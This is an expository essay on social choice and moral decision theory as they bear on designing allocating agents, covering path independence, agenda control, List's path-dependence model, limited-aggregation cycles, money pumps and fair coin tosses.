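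Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, made this idea into a condition of its own. Imagine an agent that divides a long list of options into shorter lists, chooses from each, and then chooses again among the options it has kept. Let C(A) be the set of options that the agent finds acceptable from a list A, which may contain more than one. Path independence requires that, for any lists A and B,

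C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B))

where A ∪ B is the list of everything in A or B. The agent must end up with the same options whether it chooses from everything at once or in stages.

Majority comparison fails this test. If the agent compares X with Y and Y with Z, it keeps X and Y and then picks X. If it instead compares X with Z and Y with Z, it keeps Z and Y and then picks Y.

Path independence rules out cycles of this kind. Suppose an agent picks only X from X and Y, and only Y from Y and Z. To choose from all three, it can compare Y with Z, which leaves Y, and then X with Y, which leaves X. It can also compare X with Y first, which leaves X, and then X with Z. Path independence requires both orders to give the same result, so the agent must pick only X from X and Z.

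Path independence is nevertheless a weaker condition than having a ranking. It holds, for example, for an agent that keeps every plan that is best on at least one criterion. A plan that is best on some criterion in the whole list is also best on it in any shorter list that contains the plan, so it survives every round. Any other plan that reaches the final round is beaten there on every criterion, so the agent drops it.

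Yet it does not produce a ranking. From Y and W the agent keeps both, since W has the higher total and Y the better-off worst group. From X and Y it also keeps both. If keeping both meant that the plans were equally good, X and W would be equally good too, but from X and W the agent keeps only X, which is better for every group. Y is therefore unranked against X and W, not tied with them.

The rule can also reject a compromise plan. Plan V gives the groups 14, 6, 2 and 2, so its total is 24, its worst-off group has 2, and two groups reach 5. V survives a comparison with X, Y or Z alone, because it beats each of them on at least one measure. But the agent drops V when it considers all four plans together, because V isn't the best on any measure. No preference relation between pairs of plans, even an incomplete one, can explain this pattern.

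A more serious problem is that the rule often eliminates few plans. X, Y and Z are each best on one criterion, so the agent keeps all three. If it has money for only one, it must choose in some other way, and it must wait until the end to do so. Suppose it instead keeps only the alphabetically first survivor at every stage. It picks V over X and Y over Z, then V over Y. If it compared all four plans at once, it would eliminate V and pick X. Path independence therefore requires the agent to carry every survivor forward, which is impossible if it has to spend the money at each stage.

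### How much power remains concentrated

Plott thought that dropping the demand for a ranking avoided Arrow's immediate impossibility, although he warned that the dividing lines were thin. An earlier result suggested that the gain would be small. In 1969, Allan Gibbard had shown that if society's strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be, and Arrow's other conditions stay in place, there is always a group of oligarchs. Society prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and any one of them can prevent society from preferring an option that he or she likes less.

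Blair, Bordes, Kelly and Suzumura extended this to path independence in a 1976 paper (reprinted in Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, 2007). With at least three voters, every path-independent method that satisfies the Pareto condition and independence gives somebody a veto. If that person prefers one of two options, the method never picks only the other.

The proof starts with the smallest group of voters that can make some option a beat another option b when everyone else prefers b. Suppose a member i of this group prefers a to a third option z, but z still beats a. Suppose also that i ranks b between a and z, the group's other members rank b below both, and everyone outside the group ranks b above both. The whole group prefers a to b, so a beats b. Since z beats a, path independence implies that z beats b. But only the group's other members prefer z to b, so a smaller group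 has decided a pair against everyone else, which contradicts the assumption that the original group was the smallest. Hence i can stop z from beating a, and a similar argument extends this veto to every pair of options.

The three plans illustrate the theorem for an agent with several criteria. If the worst-off group's welfare always prevails, the agent picks Y, and the other criteria matter only in ties. If the total and the worst-off group's welfare each have a veto, one plan beats another only by doing better on both. Y then eliminates Z, X and Y both survive, and the number of groups at 5 has no influence. If all three criteria have vetoes, all three plans survive. An agent can keep path independence by giving more criteria a veto, but it will then reach fewer decisions.

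A further theorem by Suzumura and his co-authors shows the same drawback. It adds the requirement that when two options tie, a shift by a single voter in favour of one of them must break the tie. No path-independent method can satisfy this requirement together with the Pareto condition, independence and non-dictatorship. Any path-independent method that meets those three conditions gives at least two people vetoes, and when they disagree, the result is a tie that no third voter can break by changing their mind.

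Weakening the conditions in other ways still leaves power unequal. *Rationality, path independence, and the power structure* (1986) identified conditions that do not imply dictatorship or oligarchy but still imply an "almost dictatorship". Sen concluded in 1995 that arbitrary power persists in some form as long as choices must show some regularity, such as the absence of cycles.

Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, avoided the impossibility by applying consistency to the chosen set as a whole. One of their conditions requires that if an agent keeps a set of options from a long list, it keeps the same set from any shorter list that contains all of them. Several methods based on majority voting satisfy this condition. From X, Y and Z together, such a method keeps all three, but from any pair it picks the majority winner. This treats the criteria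 equally but is not path independent, because an agent that works through the pairs ends with a single winner, while choosing among all three at once gives a three-way tie.

### Who controls the agenda

In 1976, Richard McKelvey modelled majority votes on policies that differ in at least two respects, with each voter preferring policies closer to their own ideal. He proved that whoever sets the agenda can arrange a series of votes that leads from any policy to any other, unless the voters' ideals happen to be balanced around a policy that no other can defeat.

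Dividing a fixed sum shows the same effect. Suppose three groups share 100 units, and a change passes if two of them gain.

| Vote | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33 | 33 | 34 | |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | Groups 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 60 | 0 | 40 | Groups 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 99 | Groups 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 33 | 33 | 34 | Groups 1 and 2 |

Three votes take the groups from a nearly equal division to one in which group 3 has almost everything, and a fourth restores the original division. Someone who wanted group 3 to win would propose the first three changes and then end the discussion. The same thing can happen without a vote, since an allocator that approved every change that helps more groups than it harms would accept all four proposals. Its standard stays the same throughout, unlike in the cycles that come from local weights.

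Someone can control the outcome without controlling the whole sequence of choices. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2002) modelled a legislature in which members take turns making proposals, each proposal is voted on immediately, and any proposal that passes replaces the earlier ones. For some common kinds of distributional policy, they found that the last proposer is effectively a dictator if enough people can make proposals. For an automated allocator that accepts requests until a deadline, this suggests that the right to submit the final request may need as much protection as the right to design the agenda. But the result concerns legislators, and it would carry over only if the allocator and the people making requests behaved similarly.

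### When earlier decisions bind later ones

Agents also make series of different decisions in which earlier ones limit later ones. For example, a court follows precedent, and a government that has promised not to raise taxes must refuse some spending. List (2004) studied such cases in *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions*. A 2002 working paper of the same title gives the full model and proofs.

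In List's model, an agent considers a series of propositions one at a time. It starts with a disposition to accept or reject each one, which is the answer it would give if it considered that proposition alone. If the propositions it has already accepted imply an answer, the agent must give that answer. Otherwise it follows its disposition. List calls this rule "priority to the past".

The process is weakly path-dependent if two orders can lead the agent to accept different sets of propositions. It is strongly path-dependent if the agent would accept some proposition in one order and its opposite in another.

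Suppose a charity decides whether to fund home nursing, whether to fund physiotherapy, and whether to fund both. It decides each question by a majority of three criteria, and rejecting a proposition counts as accepting its opposite.

| Criterion | Fund nursing | Fund physiotherapy | Fund both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients helped | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Severity of illness | Yes | No | No |
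| Value for money | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each criterion gives consistent answers, but the majority's answers contradict one another. If the charity considers the programmes separately before it asks about funding both, it approves each of them and is then committed to both. If it approves nursing and then decides not to fund both, it must refuse physiotherapy. If it approves physiotherapy and then decides not to fund both, it must refuse nursing. The criteria and the facts are the same in all three cases. (Lawyers know this pattern as the doctrinal paradox, because a court can have a majority for each of two premises and a majority against the conclusion that they jointly imply.)

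List's first result is that the process is strongly path-dependent if and only if the propositions the agent is disposed to accept cannot all be true together. If they can, the process is weakly path-dependent if and only if the agent is not disposed to accept everything they imply. For example, an agent might favour each programme but have no view on whether to fund both. If it considers the question about both last, its earlier answers commit it to saying yes, but if it considers that question first, it leaves the matter open.

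An individual could in principle avoid path dependence by thinking through all the implications beforehand, but List's second result is that groups have no such general remedy. No method that decides each proposition by the same rule and gives every member equal weight can always produce a complete set of answers that does not depend on the order in which the propositions are considered. The charity's table shows why, if its three criteria stand for three members. "Fund nursing", "fund physiotherapy" and "do not fund both" each have two supporters out of three, so the method must treat them alike. It cannot accept all three, because together they are contradictory. It cannot reject all three either, because that would mean refusing each programme and yet funding both.

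The third result concerns manipulation. Whoever sets the order can often choose the outcome, but even when the order is fixed, people may have a reason to misreport their views. Suppose the charity asks about nursing, then about both programmes, and then about physiotherapy. If everyone votes honestly, it funds only nursing. But the member who supports both programmes and cares more about physiotherapy can vote against nursing, which then fails with only one supporter, and physiotherapy passes. List proved that nobody gains by misreporting in this way if the order makes no difference and extra support never turns acceptance into rejection.

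In List's model, earlier decisions always override conflicting dispositions, so the accepted propositions never contradict one another. A charity that follows precedent will therefore have consistent records, even if deciding in a different order would have given the money to other patients. Earlier decisions can override even unanimous dispositions. In an example that List adapts from Philip Pettit, each of three ministers wants to increase spending on a different two of education, health care and defence, and none wants to raise taxes. Each increase has a two-to-one majority, but all three together require higher taxes. If the government decides on taxes last, its earlier decisions commit it to a tax rise that every minister opposes.

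List considers several solutions. If the charity required unanimity, the order of its three questions would not matter, but the charity would not decide any of them. Requiring more than two-thirds support would also leave all three undecided. In general, a high enough threshold prevents contradictory outcomes, but not weak path dependence. Letting one member decide everything works if that member is consistent.

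Majority voting also works if the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all the supporters stand on one side and all the opponents on the other. If the charity's third member wanted to fund neither programme, the line would run from the member who wants both, through the one who wants only nursing, to the one who wants neither. The majority would then agree with the middle member on every question, and the charity would fund only nursing, whatever the order of the votes.

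Sometimes the questions have a natural order, for instance because one is more fundamental than another. If members agreed on that order, the agenda-setter would lose their power, but List points out that members could still have a reason to misreport their views.

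## Moral principles that rank in circles

Some moral principles produce cycles, including principles that many people still accept after careful thought. Cycles therefore do not arise only from crude ways of combining criteria, such as majority voting.

### Small harms and a death

Many people think it is right to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden, even if one other person dies as a result. Many also think it is right to save one person from death, even if any number of others suffer a very minor harm. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) argued that one principle, which he called Aggregate Relevant Claims, explains both judgments.

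The principle applies when an agent can help only one of two groups. The agent finds the worst harm that anyone in the first group would suffer without help, and ignores any harm in the second group that is much less severe. It repeats this with the groups swapped, adds up the remaining harms on each side, and helps the group with the larger total. *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2017) bases the cut-off on sympathy. A person's harm counts if one could sympathize with their wish to put it ahead of the worst harm on the other side. Most of us could sympathize with someone who wanted to save their own arm rather than a stranger's life, but not with someone who wanted to save a finger.

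Philosophers call views of this kind limited aggregation. *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024) gives a simple example of the cycle they produce. A ship is carrying medicine that three islands need. Without it, one person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. Losing an arm is severe enough to count against a death, and losing a finger is severe enough to count against losing an arm, but not against a death. Kowalczyk also assumes that 1,000 lost arms are a greater total harm than one death, and a million lost fingers a greater total harm than 1,000 lost arms. On these views, when the ship must choose between two islands, it should go to B rather than A, C rather than B, and A rather than C.

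The captain applies the same principle each time, but the weight of a finger changes. It is positive when arms are at stake and zero when a life is. The principle gives no answer when the captain can choose among all three islands, because Voorhoeve set aside choices among more than two options.

Kowalczyk shows that this cycle can worsen everyone's prospects. In thick fog, the captain knows only that the ship is near one island and can reach one other after some delay. Three possibilities are equally likely: A is near and B is farther away, B is near and C is farther away, or C is near and A is farther away. In all three, limited aggregation favours the farther island, so the captain can decide to go there without knowing where the ship is. Every islander then has a one-in-three chance of rescue after a stressful delay, but would have the same chance without the delay if the ship went to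 the nearer island.

A captain who compared people's prospects instead of the actual harms would go to the nearer island. But the captain would know that, wherever the ship was, limited aggregation would favour the other island once the fog lifted.

### The same principle over several days

Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, argues that problems like these are decisive reasons to reject limited aggregation. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, uses Horton's numbers to construct a series of three decisions in which saving 20 arms outweighs saving one life, saving 20 fingers outweighs saving one arm, and saving a life outweighs saving any number of fingers. The agent knows about all three decisions in advance, and each group consists of different people.

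| Day | The agent saves | The agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |
| Total | 1 life, 40 arms, 1,600 fingers | 2 lives, 80 arms, 3,200 fingers |

By Wednesday evening, the agent has saved exactly half as many lives, arms and fingers as it could have. If it had faced the two totals as a single choice, it would have picked the larger one.

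Horton's original argument was about what happens when groups merge. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2025) illustrates it with four hospital wards. Ward A has one dying patient, ward B has five people who will lose a limb, ward C has 100 who will become paraplegic, and ward D has 1,000 who will lose a finger. Four lost limbs count as much as one death, and four lost fingers as much as one case of paraplegia, but lost fingers don't count against a death. If A competes with B, and C with D, the resources go to B and D. If A competes with D, and C with B, they go to A and C. Whoever pairs the wards therefore decides which patients get treatment.

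If the hospital merges A with C and B with D, it must choose between the two pairs. Some versions of limited aggregation favour B and D, because five limbs outweigh the life and 1,000 fingers outweigh 100 cases of paraplegia. But ward A would have won against ward D alone. So under these versions, adding 100 paraplegic patients to A's side and only five people with threatened limbs to D's would make A's side lose. Hart agrees with Horton that this is absurd and prefers versions that favour A and C, even though B beat A and D beat C when the wards competed one against one.

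Hart defends this by comparing the wards to football teams. A team can have the better player in every position and still lose because the other team's players work well together. Similarly, the presence of a dying patient can change whether a lost finger matters. The comparison is limited because footballers affect how well their teammates play, whereas a finger doesn't become less valuable to its owner because someone on another ward is dying. The interaction comes from the moral view itself, so the argument depends on independent reasons for that view, such as respect for the dying patient.

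Horton (2020) extended the challenge to risk in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*. In Wu's version, an agent walks down a corridor with a vast number of buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives someone else a ticket in a lottery, with one ticket per button. After the agent passes the last button, whoever holds the winning ticket, if anyone does, dies. Pressing one button seems as acceptable as driving to a shop to buy someone an aspirin, which also carries a tiny risk of killing somebody. But limited aggregation forbids pressing them all, because that makes a death certain and cures only headaches.

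Wu replies that these arguments combine two ways of thinking about a series of decisions. An agent can judge each decision by the people whom it affects. On Monday, nothing the agent does will change what happens to the people in Wednesday's choice, so it ignores them and saves the 40 arms. Or it can choose the best plan for all three days and save the two lives on Monday. Horton objects that the first approach would favour the larger total if the agent could settle all three choices at once on Monday, and finds it strange that spreading them over three days changes the answer. Horton's objection to the second approach is that an agent with a weak heart must save the arms if it will die on Monday night, but the lives if it will survive until Wednesday. Wu points out that each objection relies on the approach criticised in the other, and concludes that a defender of limited aggregation should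 choose one approach and accept its consequences.

Other common moral beliefs create the same conflict. One is that nobody has to give up even a tiny fraction of a cent so that a stranger gains a dollar. But most people would also say that a person should give up one dollar if it would bring a dollar each to a vast number of strangers. These beliefs conflict because someone who refused each tiny sacrifice separately would have refused the one-dollar sacrifice as well.

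Wu's reply shows that other credible principles share limited aggregation's problem, but an agent that allocates resources must still choose between judging each day separately and planning ahead. If it judges each day separately, it will sometimes save only half as many people as it could have. If it plans ahead, it needs to know which cases are coming, and whether Monday's patients survive may depend on a forecast about Wednesday.

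### Trading intensity for duration

Cycles of this kind can arise even when only one person is affected, as in an example by Stuart Rachels that Carlson quotes in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*. Outcome A is 1 year of excruciating agony, B is 100 years of slightly milder pain, C is 10,000 years of pain slightly milder than that, and D is a million years of pain milder still. The series continues to Z, which is 10⁵⁰ years of pain slightly milder than the mild pain in Y.

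At each step, the pain becomes a little milder but lasts 100 times as long, so A seems better than B, B better than C, and so on down to Z. Yet Rachels judged A to be worse than Z, because a year of excruciating agony seems worse than mild pain of any length. If "better than" is transitive, these judgments cannot all be true. Larry Temkin has developed similar examples, which philosophers call spectrum arguments.

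The weakest point in Rachels's example is the comparison between A and Z. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, so nobody can imagine 10⁵⁰ years, and people may treat it as just a very long time. Kowalczyk's cycle for limited aggregation is harder to dismiss in this way because it needs only a million people, fewer than many public health programmes serve.

### Adding people

Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox (1984) produces a cycle when populations differ in size. In the version below, a life with a welfare of 0 is only just not worth living.

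| Population | Original people | Additional people | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 100 | none | 100,000 |
| A+ | 1,000 at 101 | 1,000 at 40 | 141,000 |
| B | 1,000 at 75 | 1,000 at 75 | 150,000 |

A+ seems better than A, because the original people are slightly better off and the additional people have lives worth living. B seems better than A+, because it contains the same number of people and has more welfare in total, shared equally. But many people, including Parfit, think that A is better than B, because everyone in A has a much better life. (In Parfit's original version, the original people gain nothing from the addition, and he claimed only that A+ is not worse than A.)

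Someone might escape by accepting that B is better than A, but the same two steps can then be repeated from B. Each round doubles the population and cuts everyone's welfare by a quarter. After 16 rounds, there are about 65.5 million people, each with a welfare of about 1. Every step looked like an improvement, but the result is a population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that such a population could be better than A. Philosophers have since proved several impossibility theorems about populations, and Peter Eckersley applied them to artificial agents.

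### The money pump

These examples show that reasonable principles can conflict with transitivity, but not that the principles are at fault. The money-pump argument is meant to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, wherever they come from. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) is the most thorough defence of it.

In the simplest version, the medicine ship is on its way to island C to save a million fingers, and someone who controls its route makes the captain three offers. The captain first agrees to go to A instead, because a life outweighs the fingers, and then to B, because 1,000 arms outweigh the life. Finally, the captain agrees to go to C in exchange for ten doses, because 999,990 fingers still outweigh 1,000 arms. The ship is back on its original course, but ten people will lose a finger that they would have kept if the captain had refused all three offers.

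A captain who knew about all three offers could avoid this by reasoning backwards. At the last offer, the captain would pay the fee and go to C. The captain would therefore refuse the second offer, because accepting it would lead to 999,990 fingers, which is worse than saving the life. The captain would accept only the first offer and save the life without paying anything.

Gustafsson therefore changes the offers so that accepting any of them ends the series. By refusing all three, the captain can still save a million fingers without sacrificing anything.

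| Offer | If the captain accepts | If the captain refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,990 fingers | offer 2 |
| 2 | 1,000 arms | offer 3 |
| 3 | 1 life | 1,000,000 fingers |

The captain would accept offer 3, because a life outweighs a million fingers. Refusing offer 2 would therefore lead to saving the life, but 1,000 arms outweigh the life, so the captain would accept offer 2. Refusing offer 1 would therefore lead to saving the arms, but 999,990 fingers outweigh 1,000 arms, so the captain accepts offer 1 and gives away ten doses. Foresight causes this loss. If small losses never change the agent's preferences, a longer series of offers can extract any amount.

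The argument assumes that the captain knows all the offers in advance, that the captain's preferences stay the same and are strong enough that a small fee doesn't reverse them, and that only the outcomes still reachable at each point matter. Earlier money pumps that worked against agents with foresight also required them to trust that they would choose rationally even after an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this assumption with a series of offers in which every recommended choice ends the decision.

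Gustafsson doesn't claim that anyone is likely to meet such a series of offers. His point is that rational preferences should not lead to a certain loss in any possible situation. Someone who builds or supervises an agent will care more about how likely the loss is, and Wu's three days are more worrying in this respect because they need no exploiter. (Economists have also used the idea of a money pump to measure the inconsistency of purchases.)

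### Denying that "better than" is transitive

Rachels and Temkin accept the cycles and reject transitivity. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) contrasts two views of what makes an outcome good. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's value depends only on the outcome itself, so it is natural to place outcomes on a scale. On the Essentially Comparative View, different factors can matter in different comparisons. For example, duration may be decisive when comparing two similar pains, and intensity when comparing agony with mild pain. If so, A may be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

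Giving up transitivity preserves every judgment in the examples, but it leaves the agent without a way to choose from the whole list. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers a rule under which the agent rejects an option only if another option beats both it and everything it beats. In the ship example, this rule permits all three destinations and forbids paying to save 999,990 fingers when a million are available. Yet a captain who reasons backwards through the three offers still pays. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that there are several ways to pick the best option in a spectrum, none of which depends on whether one accepts transitivity. If that is right, giving up transitivity does not settle which option to choose.

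### Letting value depend on the alternatives

Another reply is that the cycle appears only because the outcomes are described incompletely. Saving fingers when one could have saved a life is callous, but saving fingers when one could have saved arms is not. If these count as different outcomes, the captain's choices contain no cycle. This reply fits limited aggregation well, since some of its defenders, including Kamm, say it would be disrespectful to a dying person even to consider someone else's finger.

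As with descriptions that include the date, it is hard to decide which differences between outcomes to allow. Gustafsson would treat two outcomes as different only if a rational person could prefer one to the other. He discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. He accepts that cowardice may matter, but not the mere fact that mountaineering was available. The person must therefore be able to say how staying at home without cowardice compares with the other options. A defender of limited aggregation would need to show that disrespect, like cowardice, is a real difference between the outcomes and not just a relabelling of the choice.

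Even if that works, the choice depends heavily on which options are available. One natural way to extend limited aggregation to three islands is to ignore any harm too small to count against the worst harm on any of them. With only B and C in reach, the captain would go to C. If A also came within reach, the captain would ignore the fingers and go to B, although A would not receive the medicine. Someone who wanted the medicine to go to C could get it there by not mentioning the dying person on A.

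### Keeping to a plan

A captain could decide at the start to refuse all three offers and stick to that plan. This would save a million fingers and lose nothing. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson objects to it in several forms. If the captain still prefers to save the life when offer 3 arrives, sticking to the plan means acting against that preference. If making the plan changes the captain's preferences, then the original preferences were the problem, which is what the money-pump argument was meant to show. If making the plan removes the ability to accept later offers, the captain no longer faces the same series of choices. And if the captain cares about keeping to plans, Gustafsson asks why a past decision should matter once the reasons for it have gone.

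These objections are strong if the question is whether cyclic preferences are rational. They matter less to a designer who only wants to prevent losses, since a system that reliably followed its plan would avoid them. But the plan raises a moral problem that doesn't arise in examples about money. To carry it out, the captain must let someone die to save a million fingers, which limited aggregation was supposed to rule out. The plan also works only if the captain knows the offers in advance.

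### Accepting gaps in the ranking

An agent might leave some pairs of options unranked, such as saving 1,000 arms and saving a life. This is plausible for such different harms, and it removes the cycle without requiring the agent to invent precise weights.

However, one gap is not enough to restore transitivity. If the life is better than the fingers and the fingers are better than the arms, then the life must be better than the arms, so there cannot be a gap between the life and the arms. The agent needs a second gap, between the arms and the fingers. It can then keep its judgment that a life outweighs any number of fingers, but it must give up the judgment that enough arms outweigh a life, which was one of the main reasons for accepting limited aggregation. Likewise, anyone who puts a gap between populations A and A+ but still thinks B is better than A+ cannot also think A is better than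 B.

Gaps in a ranking can also lead to losses, as they did for Abraham. The agent could switch from the life to the arms and then to the fingers, which it ranks below the life. Gustafsson constructs a more complex series of choices in which a cautious agent with gaps pays at the start because it cannot rule out picking a worse option later.

A modest form of planning helps here, in which the agent keeps to its original plan unless it prefers to do something else. If it planned to save the life, it has no reason to switch to the arms. It never has to act against a preference, unlike the captain who refuses to save the life at offer 3. Gustafsson replies that abandoning the plan would not be irrational either, since the agent has no preference between the options. But a designer could still build the agent to keep to its plan.

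### Giving up one of the judgments

The remaining reply is that one of the judgments in each cycle is wrong. Horton's title, *Always Aggregate*, states one solution. If harms always add up, enough lost fingers outweigh a life, and every choice can follow from a single scale. But enough headaches then also outweigh a life. An agent could instead refuse to add up the harms of different people, but it would then save one life even if a million people lost an arm as a result.

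*Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim, 2024) proposes a threshold approach to limited aggregation. A fixed threshold can prevent the cycle if harms on the same side of it add up and any harm above it outweighs any number of harms below it. If the threshold lies between losing an arm and losing a finger, 1,000 arms still outweigh a life, and a life still outweighs any number of fingers. But a single arm now outweighs any number of fingers, so the captain can no longer prefer C to B. Wherever the threshold lies, two injuries of almost the same severity can fall on opposite sides of it, and then no number of people with the lesser injury could outweigh one person with the greater.

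In spectrum cases, one can similarly accept that a year of agony is better than 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain, or hold that, at some point in the series, a slight reduction in intensity is worth any increase in duration. In the population cases, one can accept the Repugnant Conclusion, deny that adding people with worthwhile lives is always an improvement, or deny that an equal distribution with a higher total is always better. Each position is hard to believe on its own, which is why the cycles have gone unresolved for so long. But a consistent agent must adopt at least one of them or leave some of the comparisons open, and its designers can choose which before it starts making decisions.

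## When past decisions should count

An agent may also choose differently in identical cases because it remembers its past choices. Suppose a clinic has one treatment slot a week, which an agent can give to patient A, who gains 3 units of welfare from each treatment, or to patient B, who gains 2. An agent that maximizes each week's total welfare always picks A, so after ten weeks A has gained 30 units and B none. A second agent tracks each patient's total gain and treats whoever has gained less so far, or A if they are level.

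| Week | Patient treated | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | B | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | A | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | B | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | A | 9 | 6 |
| 7 | B | 9 | 8 |
| 8 | B | 9 | 10 |
| 9 | A | 12 | 10 |
| 10 | B | 12 | 12 |

The second agent picks A in four weeks and B in six, so no ranking of "3 for A" and "2 for B" can explain its choices, but a single ranking of the patients' running totals can. The agent prefers the result that gives the worse-off patient a higher total and, if those totals tie, the result that gives the other patient more. Economists call this rule leximin. In week 3 the agent prefers totals of 3 and 4 to 6 and 2, and in week 4 it prefers 6 and 4 to 3 and 6. Because it takes past decisions into account, the patients receive 6 fewer units of welfare between them. Whether equality is worth that loss is a moral question, but both agents are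 consistent.

History affects the second agent only through the two totals. When A's total is 3 and B's is 2, it treats B, regardless of which patient it treated first. An agent that took turns would treat whichever patient didn't get the last slot, so no ranking of totals could explain its choices. Taking turns may still be defensible, but it requires a reason why the latest slot matters more than the total. An agent that keeps treating A because it has already spent so much on A is harder to defend, since that spending gives A no greater claim to the next slot.

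### One treat and a coin

A record of past decisions doesn't help when there is only one treatment and two people have an equal claim to it. Many people would prefer to toss a coin, but that preference conflicts with a well-known argument for adding up welfare.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a social welfare function from assumptions about choice under risk. In the standard version of his theorem, a planner and everyone affected rank risky options by expected utility, the average utility of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. The planner is also indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. The planner must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Because of the second assumption, the planner's value for an option can depend only on the utilities it gives people.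 Because of the first, the value of an even chance of two options is exactly halfway between their separate values, both for each person and for the planner. Only a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, meets this condition for every pair of options.

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that a sum of expected benefits cannot favour a coin toss. If A and B would each gain 1 from treatment and count equally, treating either one is worth 1, and tossing a coin to decide is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Yet the toss seems better because it gives both a fair chance. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, trace the conflict to State Dominance, the condition that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however an uncertainty turns out. Small changes to the theory do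 not remove the conflict. *Fairness, risk preferences and independence* shows that even very weak concerns for fair chances violate the independence axiom, a central assumption of expected utility theory.

A coin toss also makes the past relevant. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother who has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either outright. If her daughter wins the toss, her son could argue that the mother has the same options as before and should therefore toss again. A mother who accepted this argument after every toss would never hand over the treat. Machina answers that the son has already had his chance, and that the risk he faced still counts even though it is over.

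Bradley and Stefánsson (2025), in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why a second toss would be unfair. If the mother tosses again only when her daughter wins, her son's overall chance rises to three-quarters and her daughter's falls to one-quarter. They also mention a compatible explanation, that the treat belongs to the daughter once she has won it.

### Putting history into the outcome

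In *Weighing goods*, Broome (1991) replied to examples like Diamond's by describing the outcomes more fully. "The daughter has the treat after a fair toss" and "the daughter has the treat because her mother chose her" are different outcomes, and the first may be better. If it is, the toss leads to a better outcome whichever way the coin lands, so preferring it is consistent with State Dominance. Harsanyi's sum can also favour the toss if unfair treatment harms the person who suffers it. For example, if the treat is worth 1 and being denied a chance lowers the loser's welfare by 0.2, the total is 0.8 when the mother gives the treat outright and 1 when she tosses for it.

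The main objection is that an agent could use this strategy, like adding the date to every option, to excuse any choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that expected utility theory would then no longer rule anything out. Broome therefore imposed the restriction that Gustafsson applied to cowardice, that two outcomes count as different only if a rational person could prefer one to the other. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* counters that standard decision theory assumes the description captures what matters to the agent and doesn't address whether that description is legitimate. If so, the restriction has to come from ethics.

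For an artificial agent, it is also a practical safeguard to decide in advance which facts about the past may count. If the clinic announces before week 1 that only the running totals matter, it would break its rule by treating A when A has 6 and B has 4. But if the clinic can add a new factor after every awkward choice, its records could never show that it had been inconsistent.

Redescription also fits poorly with Harsanyi's proof. The usual versions compare all possible lotteries over outcomes, including one in which the daughter is certain to get "the treat after a fair toss". No such option exists, because a toss she was certain to win would not be fair.

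Bradley and Stefánsson's own explanation is that a half chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself. If the treat is worth 1 to each child and a half chance of it is worth 0.6, the toss is worth 1.2 in total, which is more than giving the treat to either child. A planner who adds up what each person's prospects are worth to them can therefore prefer the toss.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

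An agent that prefers a fair toss may want to ignore the result afterwards. Suppose the clinic has only one slot, and A would again gain 3 units and B 2. The agent values fairness at 1.5 units, and holding a toss subtracts 0.1. The agent first decides whether to treat A at once or toss a coin. If B wins the toss, it then decides whether to treat B or treat A anyway.

Treating A without a coin toss is worth 3. Tossing a coin and following the result is worth 2.5 + 1.5 − 0.1 = 3.9. Tossing and treating A regardless is worth only 3 − 0.1 = 2.9, because a sham toss doesn't add the 1.5. But once B has won, an agent that considers only future benefits would treat A, who gains 3, rather than B, who gains 2.

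| Way of choosing | First decision | Decision if B wins | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Toss | Treat A | 2.9 |
| Sophisticated | Treat A | Does not arise | 3 |
| Resolute | Toss | Treat B | 3.9 |

A naive agent starts on the plan that looks best and later does whatever looks best at that point, so it ends up with the worst of the three results. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would ignore the toss, so it doesn't hold one. A resolute agent keeps to its plan, as the ship's captain could have done in the money pump. Trautmann and Wakker (2010) argue that resolute choice can make fair procedures consistent over time without a device that binds the agent in advance.

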